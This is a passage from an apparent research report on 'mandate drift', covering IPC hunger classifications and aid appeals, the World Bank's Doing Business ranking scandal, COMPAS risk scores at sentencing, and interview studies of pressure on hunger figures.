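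The 2019 evaluation lists targeting as a main use of the IPC, but the evidence mostly concerns choosing areas rather than households. The manual presents the IPC as a guide to where response is most urgent, and its description of the worst-affected people is meant for what the partners call "general social targeting". For example, an analyst might report that displaced people without livestock are worse off than their neighbours. This gives an agency a reason to look for such families, but doesn't identify which of them should receive aid.

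In March 2024 the International Court of Justice cited IPC findings on Gaza when it ordered further provisional measures in South Africa's case against Israel under the Genocide Convention. At that stage the judges had to decide whether there was an urgent risk of irreparable harm, and a severity rating is directly relevant to that question. The analysts' records also help a court, because the IPC manual requires analysts to document how they reached each conclusion and to provide their worksheets on request.

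A prosecutor trying to prove that a commander deliberately starved civilians needs evidence of who did what and why. The acute scale identifies dangerous food deprivation "regardless of the causes, context or duration", and analysts describe the main drivers of a crisis only in general terms. A defence lawyer could also question the consensus process, since FAO's evaluators heard concerns in some countries that political compromise had affected results.

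### From an analysis to an appeal: South Sudan

South Sudan's plan for 2026 shows how an IPC figure enters an appeal. IPC Global Partners instruct national working groups to link their yearly schedule to the UN's planning cycle, including the needs overview and the response plan, and to work closely with the groups that coordinate food and nutrition aid. An analysis completed in September, as South Sudan's was in 2025, can therefore supply figures for the following year's plan.

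In the needs overview, planners combine the food figures with information about other problems. If all 7.55 million people in the IPC count are among the roughly 10 million people in need, at least 2.45 million people are in the larger total for another reason, such as disease or displacement.

In the response plan, the agencies aimed to reach 4.3 million people, which was 43 percent of the total in need and equal to 57 percent of the IPC count. They then appealed for $1.5 billion, or about $350 for each person they meant to reach. The appeal covers several kinds of help, so nobody could derive its total from the number of hungry people alone.

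The number of people the agencies planned to reach probably depended more on the money and access they expected than on the IPC count. If the analysts had projected 6.5 million people in Phase 3 or worse, that figure would still have been more than 2 million above the agencies' target, and the agencies might have asked for the same $1.5 billion. The count could still have affected which counties they put first, and it certainly helped them explain to donors why the country needed help.

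The later IPC update, which raised the projection to 7.8 million people, illustrates how a count differs from a cost. An official who scaled the appeal in proportion would add 3.3 percent, or about $50 million. The update also added 45,000 people to Phase 5 (catastrophe), who would account for about $16 million at a uniform $350 each. But people in Phase 5 often need medical treatment and may live where deliveries are most difficult, so a uniform rate could be badly wrong for them.

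The planners used the IPC here largely as intended, since the manual lists needs overviews and response plans among the products the IPC should inform. Drift becomes a risk when a reader treats the whole chain from IPC to response plan as one measurement and concludes that a hunger survey found that South Sudan needs $1.5 billion.

### Funding after famine findings

A famine finding appears to raise more money than any other classification. FAO's evaluators called it a powerful trigger for a larger response, and also regarded it as evidence that governments and aid agencies had failed to act on earlier warnings. In Somalia in 2011, for example, analysts had warned of a worsening crisis for months, and donors gave far more after the UN declared famine in July.

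In December 2016 analysts concluded that famine had probably occurred earlier that year in and around Bama, in north-east Nigeria. In February 2017 the government of South Sudan and UN agencies announced a famine in parts of Unity State, based on IPC analysis. That May the US Congress provided an extra $990 million for famine relief.

The order of events does not prove that the classifications raised the money. A war that pushes death rates above the famine threshold also produces news reports, visits by officials and urgent requests from aid agencies, and any of these might persuade a donor. Donors also set their budgets on their own timetable. Four days after the South Sudan announcement, donors met in Oslo to pledge money for north-east Nigeria and neighbouring countries, but the organisers had arranged the conference before the announcement. Someone looking only at the dates could credit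 the famine finding with pledges that governments were already preparing.

It is also hard to tell how much the famine classification influenced the $990 million in funding. Congress meant the money for Nigeria, Somalia and Yemen as well as South Sudan, when only South Sudan had a confirmed famine. Forecasts of famine in the other three countries may have influenced lawmakers, but so may the confirmed famine, press coverage or lobbying by relief organisations. If the forecasts mattered most, early warning deserves more of the credit than the famine classification.

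Records of the funding decisions would be better evidence. A donor's internal memo might make extra funding conditional on a famine finding, or successive budget drafts might show an amount rising just after such a finding, with no other change to explain it. Researchers could also compare areas that barely met the famine thresholds with similar areas that barely missed them, although few famines have been confirmed.

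In 2025, famine findings were not enough to protect humanitarian funding in general. The IPC confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate in August and in the Sudanese towns of El Fasher and Kadugli in November. The same year, the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, and several European governments cut their aid budgets.

The findings may still have had an effect, because donors might have given Gaza and Sudan even less without them. Access was also an obstacle. In Gaza, Israeli restrictions kept out food that agencies had already bought, and in El Fasher a siege blocked deliveries. IPC Global Partners caution that a classification does not guarantee action.

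### The 2026 global headline

The *Global Report on Food Crises* adds up national estimates, many from the IPC, to give a yearly total for the world's food crises. An FAO evaluation brief describes it as a flagship product that policymakers widely reference. In the 2026 edition, the total fell from about 296 million people in 53 countries to 266 million in 47, while the share of the analysed population facing high levels of acute food insecurity rose slightly.

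The two trends are compatible because the total depends on how many people the analysts covered:

**people in crisis = population analysed × share in crisis**

The headline total fell by 10 percent even though the share of the analysed population facing hunger rose, so the population analysed must have shrunk by somewhat more than 10 percent. The smaller total is therefore not evidence that hunger eased in the areas analysed.

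Suppose a report covers five countries with 20 million people each, and 22 million of those 100 million people are in Phase 3 or worse, including 5 million in one country. The next year that country has no analysis, while the number in the other four rises from 17 million to 18 million. The reported total falls from 22 million to 18 million, which a budget officer could mistake for a drop in need.

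| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries analysed | 5 | 4 |
| Population analysed | 100 million | 80 million |
| In Phase 3 or worse | 22 million | 18 million |
| Share of population analysed | 22 percent | 22.5 percent |

Need has risen by about 6 percent in the four countries with data and is unknown in the fifth. If the fifth still has 5 million people in crisis, the true total is 23 million and the food budget should grow. An officer who saw only the reported totals would instead cut it by 18 percent.

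The officer should first compare the countries that appear in both years, then find out why the others left. A country may drop out because its crisis has passed, in which case a lower total is good news. It may also drop out because fighting stopped the survey or nobody paid for one. When comparing shares, the officer should use the revised figure for the previous year if the new edition gives one, since the slight rise could otherwise reflect a correction.

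Funding cuts make missing analyses more likely. FAO's evaluators found that in many countries IPC analysis would not continue without money from outside donors. A donor who cuts that money may later see a smaller global total and take it as a sign that less aid is needed, even though part of the drop would be due to the cut, which left analysts able to count fewer people.

The IPC's stated purposes are consistent with using the headline figure to raise awareness, but setting next year's food budget from a change in that figure is mandate drift unless someone first corrects for the change in coverage.

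### How far short of food people are

Even if coverage were identical in both years, a headcount would not show how much food each person lacks. The 2008 manual described the upper phases partly by people's access to 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. In Phase 3, people could reach that level only by selling or using up essential assets. In Phase 4 they could not reach it, and in Phase 5 they fell "much below" it. The manual did not quantify the shortfall in Phase 4 or Phase 5.

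A count can therefore stay the same while conditions seriously deteriorate. Suppose a district has 50,000 people in Phase 4, and their average shortfall grows from 500 to 900 kilocalories a day. Cereal provides about 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, so the food needed to close the gap rises from roughly 7 tonnes a day to 13, but the IPC count could remain at 50,000.

FAO's evaluators noted that researchers had criticised the IPC's famine methods for failing to capture the magnitude and duration of severe food insecurity. The same famine classification applies whether an area has 20,000 or 500,000 people. IPC Global Partners acknowledged in the 2008 manual that Howe and Devereux had proposed in 2004 one scale for a famine's intensity and another for its magnitude, judged by total deaths.

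The phases give some information about depth, since a person in Phase 5 is worse off than a person in Phase 3. A donor who looks at the number of people in each phase will learn more than one who looks only at the total.

### The case for one agreed figure

The strongest argument for using the IPC so widely is that it replaced rival assessments whose disagreements delayed aid. The 2008 manual's review of earlier systems shows why these disagreements were hard to settle. FEWS NET used five levels, from "No Alert" to "Emergency". A project in Kenya's drylands used "Normal", "Alert", "Alarm" and "Emergency", and Oxfam used three numbered types of crisis. Their definitions left room for interpretation, so a place that one team called an emergency could be in less danger than a place with a milder label from another team.

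A donor with reports from two assessment systems could not tell which place was worse off. Agencies also had a reason to prefer whichever system made their area look most urgent. A common scale with published criteria lets outsiders challenge claims that exaggerate or understate a crisis. FAO's evaluators found that users thought the analysis added the most value by being collective and consensus-based.

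One agreed measure of severity is useful, even if it is imperfect. If each agency went back to its own count, donors could not compare crises, and funding might go to whichever agency appealed most forcefully. The need for comparison is a weaker reason to use the agreed figure for decisions that depend on other facts. Donors can accept a shared count of people in Phase 3 or worse and still ask an agency to show separately how much food those people lack and which families will receive it.

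WFP's own survey method, CARI, is one way to do this. It estimates the number of food-insecure households in a chosen population. In comparing CARI with the IPC, WFP notes that CARI uses statistically representative survey data, whereas the IPC relies on existing data and consensus among analysts. Staff can also use CARI results to describe which kinds of households are food insecure, as a guide to targeting. For instance, if they find that most such households in a district are headed by widows or have no land, they can use those characteristics to decide whom to visit.

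WFP also has a household measure for monitoring programmes, including its climate and resilience work. Staff combine a household's food consumption score with information on how it copes with food shortages and whether it is protecting or giving up its livelihood. They place the household in one of four categories modelled on the IPC phases: none, stressed, crisis or emergency. WFP counts households in the last two as needing food assistance. It acknowledges in its guidance that the IPC scale was designed for larger populations. WFP is open about adapting the scale to households and uses data from the households themselves, but how well the categories identify those in need still has to be checked.

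A separate operational figure requires another survey, and its total may differ from the IPC's for the same district, which could bring back some of the old confusion. Because the category names are similar, a reader may also assume that a household in WFP's "crisis" category is the same as a person in IPC Phase 3. The household measure also does not directly record how much food a family lacks.

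The arrangement works best if each figure has its own purpose and label. Suppose the IPC count for a district is 60,000 people and WFP estimates from its survey that 45,000 need food assistance. WFP can use the first figure to compare the district with others and the second to plan deliveries, provided it explains the difference in coverage, dates and method. If it quotes 60,000 to donors but plans for 45,000 without explaining why, donors will have good reason to ask whether they are paying for 60,000 people or 45,000.

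## Case reports: business rankings and criminal risk scores

Aid agencies work under time pressure and often share a single assessment, which may encourage mandate drift. Two cases suggest that it also happens outside emergency aid. The World Bank's Doing Business report described business regulations and became a ranking that governments tried to climb. Judges came to use COMPAS, an American tool for planning the supervision and treatment of offenders, at sentencing.

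Both cases are well documented because a dispute brought in auditors, lawyers or judges, who could question witnesses and read internal records. Case reports like these can show that an assessment was put to a new use and how this happened, but not how common drift is, because few people investigate undisputed assessments.

### How Doing Business became a ranking

The World Bank first published *Doing Business* in 2003. The report measured regulations that apply to small and medium-sized local firms, such as the rules for starting a company, trading across borders and paying taxes (World Bank 2012). Staff sent questionnaires to respondents in each country and turned the answers into scores. By 2019 they were scoring 190 countries on 41 indicators, using about 490,000 data points a year, according to the Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business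 Report* (2020).

Each indicator measured something narrow, such as how long it takes to register a company. In 2006 the Bank added an overall index, which combined the topics and gave each country one rank. A country's rank also depends on what other countries do. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China's score had improved, but its rank fell from 78th to 85th because countries close to it had improved more. Someone who looked only at the rank might have concluded that China's regulations had worsened.

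In 2013 an independent panel led by Trevor Manuel, a South African minister, advised the Bank to keep the report but drop the overall ranking. Legal News (2013) quoted the panel as saying the debate was about whether a higher rank meant a country was on the right track for private-sector development. Saying that a rank shows this is a much larger claim than saying that registering a company takes 12 days. The panel also found that the yearly list gave governments perverse incentives, according to Providence Business News' *World Bank is told to dump rankings from Doing Business report*. Critics had warned for years that countries would cut taxes, wages and regulation to climb the list, as IPS News reported.

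The Bank kept the ranking. Without it, any newspaper could still have averaged the topic scores and published its own list, but that list would not have had the Bank's authority, and the Bank's staff would have had no official rank to defend.

### Reform targets and aid eligibility

Accounts differ on whether the Bank meant governments to use the report as a guide to reform. The 2013 panel described it as "intended to be a pure knowledge project", according to the South China Morning Post's *Panel recommends World Bank ditch ease-of-doing-business rankings*. The World Bank (2020) said it had designed the indicators to help countries "generate reform momentum". On the Bank's account, a government that uses the data to find and shorten a slow procedure is using the report as intended.

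A government aiming for a better rank, however, can gain places by changing only what the questionnaires cover. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, by Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), provides evidence that governments cared about the rank itself. The Bank had hired their law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. The lawyers found that Chinese officials repeatedly brought up their country's rank with the Bank's leaders, and that the two sides later set up advisory projects to improve China's results. Saudi Arabia bought advisory services from the Bank, some of them on matters that Doing Business measured. So the Bank earned money from advice that could improve a country's result on the Bank's own index.

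The report also influenced who could receive aid. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government agency that gives grants to poorer countries, selects them partly by a scorecard. For fiscal year 2006, it decided to add the cost of starting a business to the scorecard, which already included the number of days needed to start one. The agency's reasons were that cost had a strong statistical relationship to economic growth and that governments could readily act on it. The median number of days in low-income countries had already fallen from 62.

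The agency had some evidence for this new use, so it was not a clear case of drift. An agency that wants to fund countries likely to grow has good reason to look for measures related to growth. But its two reasons for using the measure conflict. If governments shorten registration to qualify for grants, the measure may stop predicting growth, as Goodhart's law suggests. For example, a country might cut registration from 60 days to 10 while new firms still wait a year for electricity. The agency would need to retest the relationship between registration time and growth after using the scorecard for some years.

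### The altered data

In June 2020, members of the World Bank's Doing Business team reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank's managers reviewed the data, its internal auditors verified that review, and the Bank published corrections that December. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* and the Taipei Times (2020) reported the results.

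| Edition | Country | As published | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78th | 85th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | Most improved economy | Not the most improved |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Not among the ten most improved | Among the ten most improved |

The auditors also interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had felt direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done so. The records support their account. Staff made 112 changes to the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions after circulating the drafts within the Bank, and the only nine changes without an adequately documented reason were the nine that the team had reported.

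Machen and colleagues investigated who was responsible. They reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees, but they did not recheck the data. By their account, the Bank was asking member governments for more capital in October 2017, when the draft showed China in 85th place. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. China would have risen to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. Another idea was to count only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but that would have raised other countries too.

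A few team leaders then looked for entries they could plausibly defend changing. They changed three, on starting a business, credit law and taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point, which returned the country to 78th place, its rank the year before. Experts disagreed about the effect of the Chinese statute behind the credit law entry, so an outsider who checked only that entry might have found its new score reasonable. Only someone who knew that the team had started from the rank it wanted could see the pattern.

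The corrections come from reviews of the data. The findings about individuals are the law firm's judgements, and some of those individuals dispute them. The lawyers concluded that Kim's aides had pressed for a better result, "presumably" at his direction, but found no proof that he ordered illegitimate changes. Kim told them his staff might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction to improve the rank. The lawyers also concluded that Georgieva played a key role. In a statement quoted in Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role.

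The lawyers also found that Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was then advising Georgieva, had helped change China's data. He denied any part in revising that edition, and she denied asking him to get involved. The lawyers found other witnesses more credible, partly because of emails and records of who had entered the Bank's buildings. Djankov said two senior officials responsible for the region had pushed to change Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. The officials denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place on the list of most improved economies, a position Saudi Arabia then took. Djankov defended withholding credit from Azerbaijan because he suspected its government of influencing the people who answered the questionnaires.

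In January 2018, the economist Paul Romer had made a separate accusation, about Chile's numbers. The Center for Global Development's *Data manipulation scandal could topple heads World Bank and IMF explained* recounts it alongside the later inquiry, but the findings on the other four countries do not show whether he was right about Chile.

Falsifying data is not in itself mandate drift, but the two are connected in the China case because the rank had become important to a government whose support the Bank wanted. In the Saudi case, the lawyers named the advisory contracts as one of several possible motives. The Azerbaijan case fits less well, since the lawyers attributed those changes to Djankov's distrust of the country. In all the cases, the pressure they documented came from within the Bank, and they said they did not mean to imply misconduct by any government's officials.

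### After the report ended

The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business on 16 September 2021, saying that trust in its research was vital. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecard still included the report's business start-up indicator. For fiscal year 2022, the agency promised its board extra information on any country that passed or failed solely because of that indicator. This check was well proportioned to the stakes, because an error in the indicator could not have changed the outcome for a country that would have passed anyway.

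The Millennium Challenge Corporation (2022) then replaced the indicator with a new one, but its scorecard now draws on Business Ready (B-READY), the successor to Doing Business. *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* (Saldinger, 2025) reports that the agency made significant changes in November 2025. According to the Center for Global Development, these included the return of a business start-up measure that relies partly on B-READY data. The growth evidence from 2005 concerned the days and costs that Doing Business recorded. The Bank had promised a new approach to assessing the business climate, so that evidence does not automatically apply to B-READY's data, which need to be tested separately.

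### From supervision plans to sentencing

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. It uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. A separate part identifies needs, such as help with housing or drug use.

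The main account of COMPAS's use at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Probation and parole departments were the first to use such risk assessment tools. Courts later adopted them as part of a wider effort to reduce reoffending, and several states passed laws requiring that judges receive the results. This new use was public and deliberate, so it was not function creep in Koops's sense, but it still needed supporting evidence.

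Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS scores were high on all three scales. The report prepared for the judge warned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as a factor in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

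### The argument in *Loomis*

Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. He said that he could not check their accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret, that they described groups rather than him as an individual, and that they took gender into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, said that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment. He added that judges did not know which population the tool compared a defendant with, and that they risked overestimating the danger that defendant posed.

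The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, and he could offer other evidence against the scores. The court accepted that the scores identify high-risk groups and cannot single out a high-risk person, but held that they could still give a judge useful information when sentencing an individual. It found that including gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on gender.

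The court did set limits. Judges may use the scores to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

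These limits follow from the purposes of sentencing, which include punishment and deterrence as well as rehabilitation and protecting the public. Suppose two men commit a burglary together and are equally to blame. One is 19 and unemployed, and was first arrested at 13, while the other is 45 and has a steady job. The younger man may well have a higher risk score, which could justify closer supervision but not a longer punishment for the same act.

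The line is harder to apply to probation. A judge who decides that an offender cannot live safely under supervision will usually send him to prison, so a score that informs that judgment also affects whether he is imprisoned. The requirement for independent reasons doesn't fully solve this, because either those reasons would always produce the same sentence without the score, or the score can decide close cases. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

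The court ruled on due process and said it was in no position to judge the scientific reliability of the research, so its permission does not show that the scores are valid. A New York study had found the reoffending scale satisfactory, and a 2010 California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Nobody had yet completed such a study for Wisconsin. Even a good result there would have supported using the scores only to predict reoffending, not to set a punishment.

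### What a warning can achieve

The court required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to list the limits on its use. It also said the written notice should tell judges that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
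- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- "COMPAS was not developed for use at sentencing" but for corrections decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

A judge can learn from such a notice what the makers intended, and a defence lawyer can cite it. But the notice can't supply the missing evidence, so a judge who reads that a score of 8 may be too high for some defendants still does not know whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4.

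The *Loomis* case offers only weak evidence on whether warnings change decisions. The judge had a warning about the purpose of the scores and mentioned them anyway, which suggests the warning had little effect. But he later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. If so, the score did not change the sentence, and the case was not mandate drift as defined here. His statement is hard to test, because he made it after Loomis had challenged the sentence and nobody can rerun the hearing without the score.

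An experiment could give judges the same case file while varying the score and whether it comes with a warning. Suppose that, without a warning, 40 percent of judges refuse probation when the score is 3 and 60 percent when it is 9. If the figures with a warning are 40 and 50 percent, the warning has halved the effect of the score. If they are 30 and 50 percent, the warning has made judges more lenient, but they give the score as much weight as before.

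In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson argued for a stronger requirement, that judges explain on the record how relevant the tool is to the case and what its strengths and weaknesses are. She noted that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and received few answers, and that the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. Her proposal would take more of a judge's time than a printed notice, which shows only that the judge received the warning, but it would give an appeal court reasoning to review.

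## Interviews: why users and producers stretch an assessment

Auditors and judges can document how an assessment came to be used for a new purpose, but their records seldom show why people in ordinary jobs use it that way. Three research teams have interviewed people who make and use hunger assessments. They asked about political interference, the demand for more detailed results, and accuracy. None set out to study mandate drift, so the motives for reuse are partly inferred from answers to other questions.

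### Who the researchers interviewed

Maxwell and Hailey's *The Politics of Information and Analysis in Famines and Extreme Emergencies* (2020) brings together case studies of Somalia, South Sudan, north-east Nigeria, Yemen, Ethiopia and Kenya. Between 2017 and early 2020 their team interviewed 339 people, eight at global level and the rest for the country studies. The interviewees were government officials, donors, UN staff and members of non-governmental organisations, chosen for their positions or recommended by earlier interviewees. The team could not get visas for Yemen and worked remotely there, and no serving Ethiopian official answered its requests. Maxwell and Hailey both sit on the committee that reviews the IPC's famine findings, so they had seen some of the disputes at first hand but were not outsiders.

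The IPC ran the second study itself, together with the Cadre Harmonisé, a nearly identical system used in West Africa. Tiba (2024), in *Study on Decision Makers' Needs for Disaggregated IPC/CH Analysis*, reports 45 interviews from late 2023, 13 of them with groups, for a total of about 66 people. The interviews covered whether participants needed results for smaller areas or for particular groups, such as women or displaced people. Everyone saw possible benefits, but about half argued that the IPC should not supply the detail needed for local targeting, because local authorities and organisations know better who needs help. (The study's summary makes the softer claim that the IPC might not be best placed "in certain contexts".) Others objected that nobody had shown local informants to be more accurate.

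For the third study, *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, Lentz and colleagues interviewed 21 people, including IPC staff, analysts from national working groups, and users in partner agencies and donor organisations. A common concern was that IPC counts are regularly and substantially inflated, although the team's own statistical tests suggest they are too low. Nobody suggested that the counts for Phase 3 or 4 were too cautious. The transcripts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many interviewees believed the counts were inflated or how sure they were.

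### Pressure to raise and lower the numbers

The people Maxwell and Hailey interviewed described pressure in both directions. In Ethiopia, some local officials raised their figures hoping to get more aid, and some did so because they expected higher levels of government to cut the figures. Suppose an official believes that 50,000 people need food and expects a 20 percent cut. If she reports 62,500, the final figure will be 50,000. She exaggerated to get an accurate result, but anyone who used her original figure would overestimate the need.

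In South Sudan the pressure was to report less severe conditions rather than fewer people. After the famine of 2017, even discussing people in Phase 5 became difficult. Authorities in South Sudan and Yemen deleted results that showed anyone in that phase. Earlier research similarly suggested to Maxwell and Hailey that numbers are often inflated where resources depend on them and sometimes lowered for Phase 5.

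The two pressures can coexist. If analysts move 8,000 people from Phase 5 to Phase 4, the number in Phase 3 or worse stays the same. Agencies can then appeal for as much money as before, while the government avoids talk of famine. Maxwell and Hailey call this kind of outcome a "Goldilocks solution", one that all parties can accept even if it does not match the evidence.

The IPC's population tables partly support the interviews. In one analysis of Yemen in 2018, 158 of 330 districts had a larger share of people in each successive phase up to Phase 4, but nobody in Phase 5. Maxwell and Hailey considered this pattern highly unlikely unless aid was reaching exactly the worst-off people. Rounding could also explain it. According to Lentz and colleagues, most national teams report shares to the nearest 5 percent, so a group of 2 percent would appear as zero. The pattern alone therefore does not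 prove interference, but reports of deleted results make it harder to dismiss.

These pressures distort the result itself rather than its use, but Campbell's law links the two.

### What makes reuse attractive

**No other data has the same coverage.** Maxwell and Hailey found that information about health, water and displacement was generally scarcer than information about food, so planners used a hunger analysis for much more than the food and nutrition work it was intended for. A health planner with no survey of her own may start from the hunger map because it at least covers the whole country.

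The people Tiba interviewed disagreed about how scarce other data are. One said that analysts do not break results down because "there is no data". Several others, especially in southern Africa, pointed to government registries, surveys and reports that analysts never open. Both views could be right in different countries. Where such sources exist, the obstacle is a shortage of time or skill, which another survey would not fix.

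**The low cost of reuse.** None of the three teams measured what agencies save by reusing a result, but Tiba gives some idea of what collecting new data costs. In an unpublished WFP pilot in Iraq, adding interviews with individuals to a household survey raised its cost by 52 percent. Separate results for a subgroup can cost far more. If 20 percent of households are headed by women, and a survey needs 400 households for a reliable estimate, surveyors must visit about 2,000 randomly chosen households to find 400 headed by women. At an invented price of $25 per interview, this raises the bill from $10,000 to $50,000, while copying the existing district figure costs almost nothing.

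The saving can be small compared with the aid that an assessment guides. One interviewee said that IPC analysis had guided $1 billion of aid in Somalia. An extra half a million dollars for data would be 0.05 percent of that. Cost therefore explains reuse better in small programmes than in large ones, unless one agency would pay for the survey and another would benefit from it.

**Donors want one agreed number.** Maxwell and Hailey write that governments, donors and aid agencies all wait for the number of people in need at the end of an analysis. With a single official figure, donors don't have to choose between conflicting estimates. Some officials in Tiba's study complained that FEWS NET and the IPC can produce very different estimates, with no clear way to choose between them.

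People may want such a figure even when they do not believe it. In Ethiopia, some analysts and donors openly admitted to Maxwell and Hailey's team that they kept two sets of figures, an official one for public use and a private one with their best estimates. But donors there and elsewhere had also paid for new information systems when the existing ones did not satisfy them, so they seem to want a second opinion as well as a single number they can quote.

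**Budget calendars.** Aid is planned by calendar year, although hunger varies with the seasons. Maxwell and Hailey reported that the UN's annual planning cycle put significant pressure on national assessments in several countries, because surveys timed for the season do not always produce results when planners need them. Suppose surveyors visit households in July, analysts meet in September, and the plan runs from the following January to December. By the last month of the plan, the survey is 17 months old. A planner who needs a figure for that month will probably stretch the last projection to cover it, although the IPC manual limits every classification to a stated period.

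Better timing would only partly help, because a country with two hungry seasons a year needs two analyses, but an appeal can use only one headline number.

An official who uses an IPC figure can say that the UN, the government and independent organisations all agreed on it. In Tiba's interviews, supporters of a wider role for the IPC argued that its consensus process gives the most impartial estimates available. This consensus is an advantage in a dispute about severity, but it covers only the question the analysts discussed. A budget that cites their rating can seem to have the backing of all those organisations, even though they agreed only on the rating.

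The agreement also does not always reflect the views of everyone involved. Maxwell and Hailey heard in all six countries that a powerful agency or an experienced individual could dominate the discussion. In South Sudan, ministers had to review the final results of any analysis of famine or extreme hunger, and at least once the agriculture minister suppressed a report.

Some producers of assessments also deliver aid or depend on its funding. WFP, for example, typically leads the food surveys that feed IPC analysis, takes part in the analysis, and distributes food. A donor told Lentz and colleagues that working group members have an incentive to inflate counts to attract money. Maxwell and Hailey's interviewees, however, described a general sensitivity about numbers and a wish to at least maintain budgets, which usually did not lead to blatant manipulation.

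An agency can benefit from the misuse of a figure without altering it. If a newspaper reports the number of people in Phase 3 or worse as the number who will starve without aid, the agency gains from the error and has little reason to correct it. The interviews contain less direct evidence of agencies leaving such errors uncorrected than of pressure to change the numbers, perhaps because nobody asked about uncorrected errors.

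### Drift led by users and drift led by producers

In user-led drift, a donor or official uses a result for a decision that its makers did not offer it for. In producer-led drift, the people who run an assessment offer it for more decisions than their evidence supports, often to keep it relevant and funded.

Somalia in early 2018 came close to user-led drift. Donors had put more than $1 billion into the previous year's response and strongly expected the next IPC analysis to show a major improvement, according to Maxwell and Hailey. They were treating the analysis as an evaluation of their spending, a use the IPC manual rules out. Interviewees in Nigeria said this kind of expectation put analysts in a bind, because donors would question the response if the results did not improve and might scale it back if they improved too much. Maxwell and Hailey do not report any budget that changed because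 of either analysis, so these cases show pressure towards drift rather than a completed example.

The demand for finer breakdowns could lead to producer-led drift. The IPC's strategy for 2023 to 2026 called for results by gender and other characteristics. Tiba's team then asked decision makers whether they needed such results, and some could not see how they would use them. One asked what an agency could do if it learned that women in a district were hungrier than men but lived in the same households. But users had also asked for more detail. West African countries requested analysis by gender in 2018, and local officials wanted to know who was most vulnerable within a region.

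It would be producer-led drift if the IPC published a breakdown by group and recommended it for choosing recipients without comparing it with household visits. Consulting users first is sensible, but this only shows that they want the breakdown, not that it identifies hungry families.

User-led and producer-led drift call for different remedies. Producers can warn users that an assessment was never intended to inform a particular decision, and users can then look for other evidence. A warning does little against producer-led drift, because the people who would write it are the ones promoting the new use, so an outside reviewer is more useful. User and producer roles also overlap in food aid. Tiba interviewed FAO and WFP staff as decision makers, although both agencies are IPC partners and help produce the results.

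### When nobody uses the warning

Using an assessment too little can be as harmful as using it too much. After the African famines of the mid-1980s, many people blamed a lack of information, and donors helped pay for new early warning systems. Buchanan-Smith, Davies and Petty (1994), in *Food Security*, studied how governments and donors used the warnings in Ethiopia, Sudan, Chad, Mali and Kenya's Turkana district during the droughts of 1990 and 1991. They concluded that famines were not necessarily hard to predict, but that information tended to play only a peripheral role in the response. In Chad, international food aid arrived 12 months after the recommendation to send it, just as farmers brought in a bumper harvest.

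Officials sometimes used the search for better data to put off a difficult decision, saying they had to know exactly who was at risk and why. Buchanan-Smith and colleagues call this an "escape-hatch". Objecting that an assessment was designed for something else can serve as the same excuse. A donor who refuses to base a budget on a hunger map may be careful or may not want to pay. One way to tell is to ask what evidence would be enough, and whether the donor will release some food while that evidence is being collected.

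Turkana had a drought contingency plan and Mali had a national food reserve, so neither had to wait for international supplies. In Turkana, the people who ran the early warning system also took part in decisions. This could create a conflict of interest, but it may have helped there because the analysts could explain to the people choosing a response what the warnings meant.

Decision makers can neglect and overuse the same assessment. In all five places, the early warning systems tracked several indicators, but decision makers relied on only one and gave it more weight than the systems' makers had intended.

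The risk of neglect also gives producers a legitimate reason to look for new uses. Buchanan-Smith and colleagues describe the view that famine prediction will last only as part of a wider information system serving several planning needs. Where war is not the cause, a system that only predicts famine may detect a major collapse about once in ten years, and its managers would struggle to justify their budget in the other nine. A system that also helps officials plan ordinary food programmes is more likely to survive until the next drought. But its data may not be good enough for those programmes, and managers worried about closure have little incentive to check.

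### How far interviews can show causes

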